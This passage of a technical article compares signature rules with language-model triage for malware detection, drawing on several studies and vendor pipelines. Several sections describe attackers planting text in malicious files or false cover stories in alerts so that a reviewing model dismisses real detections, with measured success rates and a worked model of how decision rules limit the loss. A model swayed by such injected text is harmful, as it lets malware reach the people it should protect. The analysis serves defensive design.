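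Attackers can also trigger false matches. A pattern rule checks only whether certain content is present, not who put it there, so an attacker who controls part of a harmless item may be able to make it match. These false alarms waste analysts' time and may lead a company to switch off a useful rule.

### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty detection update can do more damage than a wrong verdict. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers an update that crashed more than eight million of them, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

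The update contained detection content, which tells the software already on a computer what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the content was meant to detect new attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. This type of content had 21 input fields, but the installed software expected 20. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the mismatch made the software read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed the system. Three April updates for the same new capability had worked as expected.

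No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not have exploited the bug. The harm came from sending one untested combination to millions of computers at once. A rule that merely matches the wrong files, including one written by a model, can spread just as quickly.

### When the evidence does not fit

A language model can only use the data it is given. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on raw logs from an infection that began when someone visited a fake download page for Google Authenticator. Of the incident's 3,694 log entries, 158 fit in the context window of Claude Sonnet 4, 104 in that of DeepSeek V3, and 22 each in those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

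All four models identified the infected computer, but none found the fake website or any of the attacker's three servers. Only the earliest entries fit within the models' input limits, and these were mostly routine start-up activity from before the attack. Newer models can take in more text, but Cadet and colleagues note that one incident can produce millions of entries.

From the signature alerts alone, an analyst could have found two of the five answers the researchers were looking for. These were the infected computer's address and the attacker's servers. The alerts did not include the computer's name, its user or the fake website. Claude and DeepSeek got three answers from the raw logs, and would have had four with the alerts as well.

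Both models found all five when ordinary software first searched the logs and gave them short summaries of the results. They also did so in three other malware incidents. However, the researchers had developed the search queries for these types of attack and checked them against known attack data, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

### The workflow that reached 93%

A May 2026 Help Net Security article, *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, described models that missed every malicious alert until researchers gave them a set of predefined queries, which raised their accuracy to 93%. The article covers research from Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov's *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026).

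The researchers took two 30-minute sets of logs from one web server in a public dataset. One covered an attack in which someone explored the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. The other came from a quiet period. They then invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and asked four small models whether it indicated a real attack.

In the baseline test, a model received the alert and an overview of the network log, with the number of events, the most frequent signatures and the most active addresses. In the workflow, the same model worked in stages:

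1. It chose up to four predefined queries, could write one of its own, and had to pick keywords for a search of the other logs.
2. Ordinary software checked the queries, limited their output and ran them.
3. The model summarised the results.
4. In a fresh prompt, the model read the summary and answered malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round.

The researchers ran each test 100 times per model. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

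| Model | Attack, baseline | Attack, workflow | Quiet period, baseline | Quiet period, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

The paper's text describes the baseline models as calling the attack benign, but its figures show that 264 of the 400 verdicts counted as missed alerts were "uncertain" and only 136 were "benign". A company that sends uncertain cases to an analyst would still have reviewed those 264. The same policy would create extra work in the quiet period, when 43% of the workflow's verdicts were "uncertain". GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but never cleared the harmless alert, so it would have saved the analysts no work on that alert.

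The workflow gave the model more evidence as well as more structure, though Help Net Security attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure. One run found 286 failed logins for a single user in logs that the baseline overview did not cover. The prompts also told the model to look for repeated login failures, which is what this attack had left behind. Every run used the same invented alert and one of two sets of logs, so the 93% measures how reliably the models handled one attack and does not predict how many of a company's real attacks they would catch.

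### Access to the logs is not enough

A larger test had less encouraging results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which belonged to an attack. All the agents used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

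Many of these mistakes followed an empty search. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result doesn't show that an alert is harmless, because the agent may have searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Most alerts are harmless, so dismissing an alert after an empty search is usually correct, and a company that looks only at overall accuracy may not notice the missed attacks.

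Asking the model to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a stricter workflow. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough. This workflow missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated only 12 harmless ones.

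The drop in missed attacks seems to come from how the investigating agent searches, and probably not from the challenge or the judge. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone and the full workflow each caught 50 of 54 attacks. The extra agents reduced false alarms from five to one. The researchers had tuned the agents' instructions on other alerts from the same simulated network. The attack alerts were also very similar, since 220 of the 225 came from two kinds of website scanning. On a second simulated network, the workflow caught 19 of 20 attacks.

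Detection depended heavily on the choice of model. With the same workflow, Qwen3.5 9B caught 50 of the 54 attacks and Llama 3.1 8B caught five.

### False statements, changing answers and cost

Models also report things that the evidence does not support. In one incident that Cadet and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 listed the victim's own computer among the suspicious outside addresses. In another, it kept confusing the computer's account with its user's, however much context it received. In an example from Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 concluded from seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes that a script was using stolen credentials, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The logins were harmless, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern.

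A language model can give different answers to the same input. In the baseline test by Eilertsen and colleagues, Qwen3 30B was given the same overview of the attack 100 times and classified it as benign 35 times and uncertain 65 times. A hash lookup would have returned the same answer every time. The workflow did not remove this variation, and it added some for Gemma, which classified the attack as benign in all 100 baseline runs but gave all three verdicts in the workflow.

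We have less evidence on how often models refuse to analyse material when no attacker has tried to make them refuse. Tsegai and colleagues scored only dismissals and escalations, and Eilertsen and colleagues counted only benign, malicious and uncertain verdicts, so neither study measured refusals. Refusals are a plausible problem because malware analysis involves material that a model's safety rules may cover. Models do sometimes leave answers unfinished, as Talos found when its small local model repeatedly stopped before finishing.

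A single analysis costs little. Tsegai and colleagues paid between $0.016 and $0.107 per alert for the five common designs and $0.109 for their own. Cadet and colleagues estimate $0.008 per incident with DeepSeek and $0.12 with Claude, or $240 and $3,600 a month for a team that runs 1,000 analyses a day. Spending more did not reliably help. Among the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the number of missed attacks was lowest for the design that used the fewest tokens and highest for the one that used the most.

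### Older detection methods and AI-related malware

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found little sign of older tools failing against malware that uses AI or was written with its help. Its 405 samples ranged from ransomware with a built-in language model to ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 had triggered alerts.

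Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that was probably written with help from a language model. The most widespread, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. Its code-signing certificate at first kept it from looking suspicious in checks of the file itself. Unit 42's products caught it because the signer was unusual, the contents looked compressed or encrypted, and a sandbox test confirmed that it was malicious.

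Unit 42 credits sandboxes and behavioural analysis for much of the success, so the result supports conventional detection in general more than signatures in particular. The report is also a vendor's account of its own products, and 12 samples are too few for a precise detection rate.

Unit 42 searched for exact hashes, so it would not have counted a copy that differed by one byte. Its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, long before Hades, Gaslight and GuardBreaker. The data cover almost none of the malware that carries text aimed at a model, which limits Unit 42's conclusion that the AI component does not evade detection.

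### Models that write signatures

A model can also write the rules before scanning starts. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues presented *LLMDYara*, an Alibaba Cloud system that turns malware samples into YARA rules.

The system first extracts strings and decompiled functions from the samples. It also calculates what the team calls a DNAHash, a fallback for files whose strings are encrypted and whose code is too hard to read. Ordinary software then removes strings also found in harmless files and functions from common libraries. A model then chooses which of the remaining features are distinctive. For code, it marks a short passage and explains its purpose, for example that it decrypts data with a changing key. The system converts the passage to bytes, replaces values that are likely to vary with wildcards, and adds the result to a rule.

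The team had to fine-tune its model, or train it further on examples of the task, because it had returned answers in the wrong format and picked unsuitable strings. The researchers used 75,591 samples from 151 malware families. They built the rules from 17,435 of these and tested them on the other 58,156 to see whether a rule recognises relatives of the malware it came from. They also ran the rules on 2.3 million harmless files to count false alarms.

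Rules that a language model writes from a malware sample need to be tested on other files, because the malware's author wrote the material that the model chooses from. If the author included text from legitimate software, the model may write a rule that flags that software. Injected text could also lead the model to base a rule on the wrong part of the file. The model's explanation of the rule offers little protection, since the same text may have influenced it, but a test on other files doesn't depend on that explanation.

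Even 2.3 million harmless files will not include the programs that a company has written for its own use, so the company should try a new rule on its own files before letting it block anything. The malware in the team's test came from public collections, and most of the people who wrote it had probably never considered a model that writes rules. The test is therefore a good measure of ordinary mistakes, but it provides little evidence about mistakes that attackers cause deliberately.

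### The two methods compared

| | Signatures | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What they miss | New malware, and known malware after a change to the content that the rule checks | Evidence that does not fit in the prompt or that the agent did not search for |
| False alarms | Legitimate files that match a broad or faulty rule | Harmless activity that the model misinterprets |
| Cost | Almost nothing per file, plus the work of writing and testing rules | About $0.01 to $0.12 per case in the studies by Tsegai and Cadet and their colleagues |
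| Repeatability | The same rules give the same result on the same file | The verdict can change from run to run |
| Exposure to injected text | Cannot follow or believe it, but added content can prevent or provoke a match | Can follow its commands, believe its claims or stop the analysis because of it |

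## How signatures and language models are combined

Signatures and language models make different mistakes, so many companies use hybrid pipelines, in which both contribute to the decision. These pipelines differ mainly in which files the model reads and whether its answer can override a signature match.

### Signatures choose what the model reads

A company with more files than it can afford to send to a model can put the signatures first:

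1. Ordinary software checks every file against a large set of rules.
2. A file with no rule hit goes no further.
3. A model reads the material around each hit and gives a verdict.
4. An analyst reviews the cases that the model calls suspicious or cannot settle.

Nextron Systems, which makes the THOR scanner, checks newly published software this way. According to its *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026), the company scans an average of 114,000 new packages and extensions a day from ten sources, including PyPI, its JavaScript counterpart npm, and browser extension marketplaces. About 4,618 of them (4%) match at least one rule and go to the model. The model settles about 4,500, and the remaining 100 or so go to an analyst.

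For each hit, the model receives the text that matched the rule and 2,048 bytes of surrounding content, not the whole package. It also receives file names and the package's metadata, which the system treats as untrusted and not as proof that the package is harmless. If several files in a package have hits, the model receives the hits together. It returns a verdict, a confidence value and a recommendation on whether the package needs deeper analysis.

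This first triage costs $2.88 a day. The model reads 20.9 million tokens a day, or about 4,500 per package, and writes about 27 tokens per package. The cost does not include the analysts' time or RuneAI, a separate agent that an analyst can start when the extracts are not enough. RuneAI can retrieve and inspect other files from the package.

The content around a hit often explains why the rule matched. For example, one rule flags long blocks of encoded data, which malware authors use to hide code. Programming tools also produce such blocks when they add a source map, which links compressed code to the original. A source map's label is right next to the data, so the model can mark the hit as a likely false alarm without seeing the rest of the file.

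Nextron Systems illustrates the pipeline with a malicious extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, from November 2025. The extension imitated a popular set of file icons, with the same appearance and a similar name but a different publisher. Version 5.29.0 was clean, but version 5.29.1 contained two hidden programs, one for Windows and one for macOS.

The company's software found the new version shortly after its release, unpacked it and passed the files to THOR. Nobody had written a signature for this malware, but the files matched two general rules written to detect features that many attack tools share. An analyst confirmed the matches, recognised the imitation and found a link to GlassWorm, a malware family that other researchers were reporting at the time. The company then reported the extension to Microsoft.

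This detection did not involve a language model, because the model stage has only run since early May 2026. Today the model would process the hits before the analyst saw them. The case is good evidence that general rules can find new malware, but it doesn't show what result a model would have produced from short extracts of two compiled programs.

Microsoft uses a similar arrangement to check links in software packages. *The Changing Role of Low-Fidelity (LoFi) Signals in the AI Era* (Vainstein, 2026) describes a service that processes billions of files a day. It scans about 150 million of them for web links and checks those links against threat intelligence and rules of thumb. On their own, these checks produced about 40,000 blocking detections a day. Microsoft then added a model that reads the code around each link to determine, for example, whether an install script downloads something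 from it or the documentation only mentions it. Blocking detections fell to about 20 a day.

The article gives no figures that show how much of this drop is an improvement. Vainstein writes that many of the 40,000 detections were genuine threats, so the drop must include some of those. Other parts of the service may already block them, which would fit Vainstein's remark that the remaining 20 are mostly new threats that the other engines were missing. But the model may also be letting some genuine threats through.

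### Both examine everything

A company can also give every file to both:

1. The signatures and the model examine each file independently.
2. Software compares the results.
3. Depending on the company's policy, one finding is enough to flag the file, or both must agree, or an analyst looks at the disagreements.

*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports a test on the 9,981 programs for Apple computers and phones that VirusTotal received for the first time on 18 October 2025. More than 70 antivirus engines checked the programs, and so did the language model behind Code Insight, which had no access to the engines' results. Of these programs, 67 were flagged by at least one engine and 164 by the model.

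The signature engines and the language model each corrected some of the other's mistakes. Thirty of the engines' detections were false alarms by Microsoft's engine, and Microsoft corrected its signatures on 31 October. The model also found a program that downloads a script and steals data, which no engine had flagged but three detected nine days later. Another program, which showed a fake Adobe login page to steal passwords, still had no detections on 3 November.

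Quintero and colleagues report nearly 100 programs that only the model flagged, although their other figures imply at least 130. Many of these were adware, game cheats or tools for pirating software, which are suspicious but not always malicious. At least one was a clear false alarm. The model correctly described how a component of Hopper, a reverse-engineering program, communicates with other software, but wrongly concluded that the component was malicious.

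Even here, other software first reduced each program to its entry points, imported functions, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions, so the model did not process the whole program.

### The model's findings become signatures

A model can also be used to find malware that a signature then detects:

1. A model, or an analyst with a model's help, works out what is distinctive about a malicious file.
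2. The model or the analyst writes a rule for it.
3. The company tests the rule on harmless files.
4. The rule runs on all new files without any further use of the model.

The Colombian campaign followed most of these steps. After the model had described the first file, VirusTotal searched the model's other descriptions of SVG files for the word "Colombian" and found 44 files from the campaign. No antivirus engine had detected any of them. The staff then wrote the YARA rule that produced 523 matches. The rule ran on a year's files, whereas the model had only just started to read SVG files, so the higher count does not mean that the rule was better at recognising the malware.

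Microsoft also creates signatures from suspicious files when it scans drivers, but Vainstein does not mention a language model in that process. Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. Microsoft receives about 70,000 driver submissions a month, containing about a million files. Its broad rules match around 19,000 files that can redirect network traffic, 5,000 that can shut down other programs and 500 with packed or disguised code. Legitimate drivers also have these features, so Microsoft records the matches but does not block the files.

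Microsoft escalates the top 4% of hits to malware analysts, who compare these files with other evidence and then write signatures precise enough to block malware safely. The process adds about five blocking detections a month, each of which typically identifies 10 to 100 malicious files. If the three rules above were the only ones, the top 4% would be about 980 files a month, which specialists could realistically review. The article gives no estimate of how much malware is in the other 96%.

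*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model writes the rules itself. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro reports of what 4,307 malicious programs had done in a sandbox, and it wrote 13,998 rules to recognise that behaviour. They then discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs, did not work properly, or failed to match the malware it came from, which left 8,648 rules.

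Models that judge one file at a time often mistake unusual behaviour for malicious behaviour, and the test on harmless programs corrects this. Gemini had called a harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers had Gemini write a rule for this behaviour, the rule matched 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs, so the behaviour is unusual but not a reliable sign of malware.

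Saul and colleagues grouped similar rules. In the finished system, a program that matches no rule counts as benign, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious. The language model classifies programs that match one to six groups. Saul and colleagues also tested a majority vote among the rules, the language model and a conventional machine-learning classifier that uses features such as file size and imported functions.

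| Method | Malware detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on a sample of 1,000 programs | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Rules, with the model deciding unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Conventional classifier alone | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Majority vote of all three | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The model was therefore much more useful for writing rules and deciding unclear cases than for deciding every case on its own. But the conventional classifier did just as well on average as the rules and model together. The main advantage of the rules was that their performance stayed fairly steady for the whole year of the test, while the classifier started to miss much more malware after about eight months.

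The programs dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini might have learned about them in training. To check this, the researchers had a newer version of Gemini write rules from malware first seen in 2026. Those rules detected 93.9% of 589 other samples from the same year, almost the same rate as in the main test.

### The case for combining

Nextron Systems and Vainstein make similar arguments for combining signatures with language models. Signature rules are cheap enough to run on every incoming file, so a company can pay for a model only when there is a reason to examine a file further. Rules also check all of a large package, whereas a model may miss a few malicious lines in it.

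The language model can use context to assess what a flagged link or block of data is for, so a company can use broad rules that would otherwise produce too many false alarms. Vainstein describes the division of work as "LoFi for breadth, AI for context, and analysts for the hardest calls". LoFi, or low-fidelity, refers to checks that take little compute but are often wrong.

The lasting product of combining signatures with language models is better rules. Once analysts confirm a new kind of malware, a signature can block it everywhere, with the same result each time.

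The argument from cost is weaker than it was. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of scanning agent skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts that an AI agent loads to carry out a task. A Cisco scanner that sends each skill to a model in a single prompt cost $0.0004 per skill with Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, and $0.031 with GPT-5.4. Sending 114,000 items a day to a model would therefore cost about $46 a day with Qwen3.6 or $3,500 with GPT-5.4. Software packages are often much larger than skills, so the real cost would be higher, but the cheaper option may be affordable for many security companies.

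The argument from repeatability applies only to decisions made by rules alone. When Yang and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on a set of skills from public sites, its verdict changed for 16.3% of them. The figure was 57.4% for an NVIDIA scanner that also combines rules with a model. Both scanners' overall accuracy hardly changed from run to run, so a company that tracks only accuracy would not notice how unstable the individual verdicts are.

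A language model can describe a file while fixed rules determine the verdict. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) had six models list suspicious and reassuring features of programs, then calculated each verdict from the type and severity of the features. Anyone can check that calculation or repeat it later with different weights. But for all six models, the calculated verdicts were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than verdicts the model gave directly. The lists also varied between runs, so the fixed calculation did not make the whole process repeatable.

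### Files that never reach the model

When signatures choose what the model reads, the model cannot catch what they miss. Nextron Systems acknowledges this limitation in its pipeline, where about 109,400 packages a day match no rule and are not examined further.

How much malware a pipeline misses when it applies signatures first depends on the rules. Choi also ran YARA rules on the programs in the MARS study, and 251 of the 298 malicious Linux programs had no match. In a pipeline that put these rules first, at least 84% of the Linux malware would have passed without reaching a model. When the six models were given the evidence directly, they each raised an alert for between 59% and 95% of the same malware. The rules would also have been a poor filter, since 50 of the 97 Linux programs they matched were harmless.

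These rules were unusually poor. None was written specifically for Linux, and only three matched anything. A commercial scanner developed over years should do far better, but the example shows that a good model helps little if the rules that run before it do not cover the malware.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic picture by testing stronger rules. It compares 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. GuardDog, a free rule-based scanner, detected 89.9% of the malicious packages and had no match for the other 647. IntelGuard, which gives a model examples of known malware to compare with the code, detected 93.8%.

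GuardDog and IntelGuard together caught 86.3% of the malware when both had to flag a package, and 97.4% when a flag from either was enough. Requiring both flags approximates a pipeline in which the language model reads only the packages GuardDog has flagged, although in the test IntelGuard read the packages without seeing GuardDog's hits. At these rates, such a pipeline would miss about 880 of the 6,420 malicious packages, compared with about 170 if both tools examined every package and either could raise an alarm.

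Flagging a package when either tool does catches more malware than requiring both to agree, but it also raises more false alarms. Among the 7,288 harmless packages, accepting either tool's verdict produced about 258 false alarms, compared with about 29 when both had to agree. At those rates, a stream of 114,000 mostly harmless packages a day would produce roughly 4,000 false alarms under the first rule and 450 under the second. Analysts could not handle anywhere near 4,000 a day, which helps explain why a company might require agreement and accept the extra misses. Both daily estimates are probably too high, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms.

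GuardDog's misses were concentrated in particular kinds of attack. It detected more than 94% of packages that steal data or run system commands, but only 27% of those that inject content into web pages and 7% of those that build and run new code while the program is running. An attacker who uses one of the poorly detected methods is therefore much more likely to evade GuardDog than its average detection rate suggests.

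The results may also overstate GuardDog's performance. Before the test, Guo and colleagues had experts check whether each supposedly malicious package was malicious, and the experts used GuardDog and another rule-based tool to find the code to examine. They may have been more likely to reject malware in which neither tool flagged any code. Guo and colleagues still recommend using GuardDog first when money is limited, with a model checking the packages it flags.

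A model can also miss malware in a file it analyzes if it is given the wrong part of the file. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. A fixed formula chose the functions that seemed most informative, and the model could then request up to 30 more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight models, read about 40 functions per program, out of an average of about 1,000. It classified 65% of the malware as malicious, escalated 12% and cleared 23%. It cleared 94% of the harmless programs.

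In earlier tests with a smaller model, the extra functions mostly helped it clear harmless programs. They rarely helped it find malware when the first selection contained nothing suspicious, because the model had no lead to follow. Extracts around rule hits, like those in the THOR pipeline, are probably a better starting point than a general formula. But Nextron Systems does not report testing its extracts on known malware to see how often they are enough.

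### When the model can dismiss a hit

Injected text is most useful to an attacker when signatures run first and the model can then dismiss their hits. In the THOR pipeline, no person reviews about 98% of the packages that reach the model, so a false benign verdict would normally end the examination. The attacker also wrote the matched text and usually the surrounding content, which together make up most of what the model reads about the package.

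Cisco's scanner for agent skills avoids this risk. The model can add to the rules' findings or raise their severity, but cannot remove any. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, has a second model step that reviews all findings and keeps only those it can confirm. Yang and colleagues tested both scanners with three models on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills.

Adding a model raised the Cisco scanner's detection rate from 36.1% to 88.1–95.1% and its false-alarm rate from 12.0% to 16.6–17.8%. SkillSpector's detection rate rose from 52.0% to 68.7–94.2%. Its false-alarm rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% and 10.3% with two of the models, a reduction the Cisco design could not have achieved, but rose to 22.2% with GPT-5.4.

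Letting the model dismiss findings also led to misses. In 109 cases, counting each combination of skill and model separately, SkillSpector with a model let through a malicious skill that its rules alone would have blocked. Most of these cases involved Qwen3.6. The study was not designed to test text aimed at the reviewing model, so the 109 cases are better evidence of ordinary misjudgement than of successful injection, though an attacker would be trying to cause the same outcome.

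SkillSpector missed other malicious skills because its designers had told the model not to report the kinds of attack that the rules were supposed to cover. When the rules failed to match such an attack, it went unreported. The Cisco scanner left out content above a size limit, and in 39 cases the omitted content included the instructions that the model needed to read.

Letting a second model dismiss cases carries a similar risk. Sava and colleagues calculated that having Gemini 3.5 Flash review the 44 programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had escalated would shrink the queue to 35. However, the second model would clear two malicious programs that would otherwise have gone on to deeper analysis.

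A model can also refuse without an attacker causing it to. When Saul and colleagues tested Gemini alone, it returned errors for three of the 500 reports on malware because they were blocked for prohibited content. The THOR pipeline would send such cases to an analyst if its software counts a refusal as inconclusive.

### The missing miss rates

Neither Nextron Systems nor Vainstein reports how many malicious files their pipelines missed. Their figures measure how much work the pipelines save, and a pipeline that wrongly dismissed half the malware could save just as much. Nextron Systems has found and reported more than 100 malicious packages, but acknowledges that this count does not show how many it missed. VirusTotal's one-day test did not measure missed malware either, because nobody manually checked the thousands of programs that neither the engines nor the model had flagged.

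Checking a random sample of unflagged packages would not help much, because malware is rare. At 114,000 packages a day, the THOR pipeline would have scanned more than 20 million between November 2025 and June 2026. If it had missed as many malicious packages as it reported, a random sample of 100,000 unflagged ones would probably contain none of them.

A better method would use malicious packages that other researchers discovered later. The company could run each one through the rules and model as they were on the day the package was released, and record whether a rule matched it, whether the model dismissed it and whether it reached an analyst. This would still leave out malware that nobody has discovered, but it would separate the misses caused by the rules from those caused by the model.

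## How the decision rule changes what an injection can achieve

Without miss rates from real pipelines, outsiders can't calculate how much more malware injected text would let through. An example with invented figures can still show how much that increase depends on the decision rule, the rule for handling a file when the signatures and the model disagree.

Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious. Its signatures match 80% of the malicious files and 4% of the harmless ones. Its language model flags 90% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones. Attackers then put injected text in every malicious file, which halves the share of malicious files the model flags to 45% but doesn't affect the signatures.

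The example also assumes that the two tools make errors independently, which means the model is equally likely to flag a malicious file whether or not the signatures flagged it. The example makes the same assumption about harmless files.

In the formulas, s is the share of malicious files that the signatures match (0.80) and m is the share that the model flags (0.90, or 0.45 under injection). For harmless files, the corresponding shares are a (0.04) and b (0.01).

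### Both must agree

caught = 100 × s × m

false alarms = 99,900 × a × b

Without injection, the company catches 100 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 malicious files and gets about 40 false alarms. With injection, it catches 36.

The same formulas describe a pipeline in which the model reads only the files with a signature hit and can clear any of them.

### Either is enough

caught = 100 × [1 − (1 − s) × (1 − m)]

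false alarms = 99,900 × [1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)]

The company now catches 98 files, or 89 under injection. The model can only add flags, because a file with a signature hit stays flagged regardless of the model's output. Even if injected text reversed all of the model's flags, the company would still catch the 80 files with signature hits. It would catch none in that case if the rule required both the signatures and the model to flag a file.

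This rule also raises about 4,955 false alarms, so only one flagged file in 52 is malicious. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. In this example, harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless files produces far more false alarms than real detections.

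However, 3,996 of those false alarms come from the signatures. A company that already reviews every signature hit would get only 959 more false alarms by adding a model that can escalate files but not clear them. An attacker could try to add to these by planting text that makes the model flag harmless files. This would waste analysts' time but would not remove a real detection from the queue.

A tool that raises too many false alarms can make this decision rule unusable. When Guo and colleagues accepted a flag from either GuardDog or Packj's static scanner, Packj added 6,015 false alarms on the 7,288 harmless packages. The share of flagged packages that were malicious fell from 97% to 50%, in a test where nearly half of all packages were malicious.

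### Precise signatures are final

A company can also divide its signatures into precise and broader ones, and have the model judge only the files that only the broader ones hit. Suppose the precise signatures hit 50% of the malicious files (p) and 0.01% of the harmless ones (q).

caught = 100 × [p + (s − p) × m]

false alarms = 99,900 × [q + (a − q) × b]

The company catches an average of 50 + 30 × 0.90 = 77 files, with about 50 false alarms. Under injection, the average falls to 50 + 30 × 0.45 = 63.5. The company gets about ten more false alarms than it would if both had to agree, but it loses 13.5 files to injection instead of 36.

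The next case adds a check that scans files for injected text before they reach the model. It detects 80% of the injected files (k) and sends them to an analyst, who is assumed to be always right.

caught = 100 × [p + (s − p) × (k + (1 − k) × m)]

Of the 30 malicious files that would have gone to the model, the analyst receives 24 and catches them all. The model reads the other six and flags 2.7 on average, so the total returns to 76.7. Part of that recovery comes from the analyst's perfect accuracy, since the model would have caught only 21.6 of those 24 files even without injection.

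The calculation leaves out the check's own false alarms. About 3,986 harmless files also reach the check, and each 1% of them that it wrongly stops adds about 40 files for an analyst to read.

| Decision rule | Caught, no injection | Caught, half of flags reversed | Caught, all flags reversed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 72 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| Either is enough | 98 | 89 | 80 | 4,955 |
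| Precise signatures final | 77 | 63.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Precise signatures final, with check | 77 | 76.7 | 74 | 50, plus the check's own |

### The model's power to clear a file

The injected text is equally persuasive in every row, and lowers the model's detection rate by 45 percentage points. The first three rows differ in how many malicious files depend on the model's answer:

loss = malicious files that depend on the model × drop in the model's detection rate

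When a signature and the model must both flag a file, 80 files depend on the model and the loss is 36. When a match on a precise signature is final, 30 files depend on the model and the loss is 13.5. When either one is enough, the model can't clear any signature hit, so the loss is 9, all from the 20 files that the signatures missed.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the closest measurement of this effect. It simulated attacks on a 200-person company with systems modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Ordinary software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model reviewed the alerts. When the model was free to close any alert, it cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three. Depending on the model, it also removed every trace of 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue, even though no attacker tried to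 influence it.

In a second design, Canale limited the model's power in advance by sending rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score to analysts whatever the model concluded. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts this way and the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new simulations, however, it missed four attacks.

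Canale also tested an adaptive attacker who wrote false cover stories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, was allowed to close alerts and already dismissed some attacks without injection. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to dismiss 56% of the rest. Against the limited design with Gemini 4, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. The model closed the targeted alert twice, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. Seven attacks is a small sample, and an attacker who succeeds a third of the time would still fail on all seven about 6% of the time.

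The limit has to depend on something other than the model's own confidence. Canale's pipeline also required a confidence of at least 0.9 before the model could close an alert, but a small model trained for the task gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the requirement never prevented it from closing an alert. One version of that model missed 15 of the 25 attacks.

Precise signatures also protect fewer files when the malware is new. If they matched 10% of the malicious files in the example instead of 50%, and the broader signatures still brought the total to 80%, the company would catch 73 files without injection and 41.5 with it. Canale's pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

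### When the errors are not independent

A malicious file that is hard for one tool is often hard for the other. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe how medical statisticians handle the same problem. They add a covariance term, c, which is positive when two tests tend to miss the same cases:

caught when both must agree = 100 × (s × m + c)

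caught when either is enough = 100 × [1 − (1 − s) × (1 − m) − c]

With the example's detection rates and no injection, c can range from −0.02 to 0.08. At 0.08, the model catches everything the signatures catch. Shared misses then raise the number of files caught from 72 to 80 if both must flag a file, but lower it from 98 to 90 if either is enough, which is no more than the model catches alone.

The errors of real tools can be far from independent. In the npm test by Guo and colleagues, about 170 malicious packages got past both GuardDog and the model-based IntelGuard. If the two tools' errors had been independent, about 40 would have.

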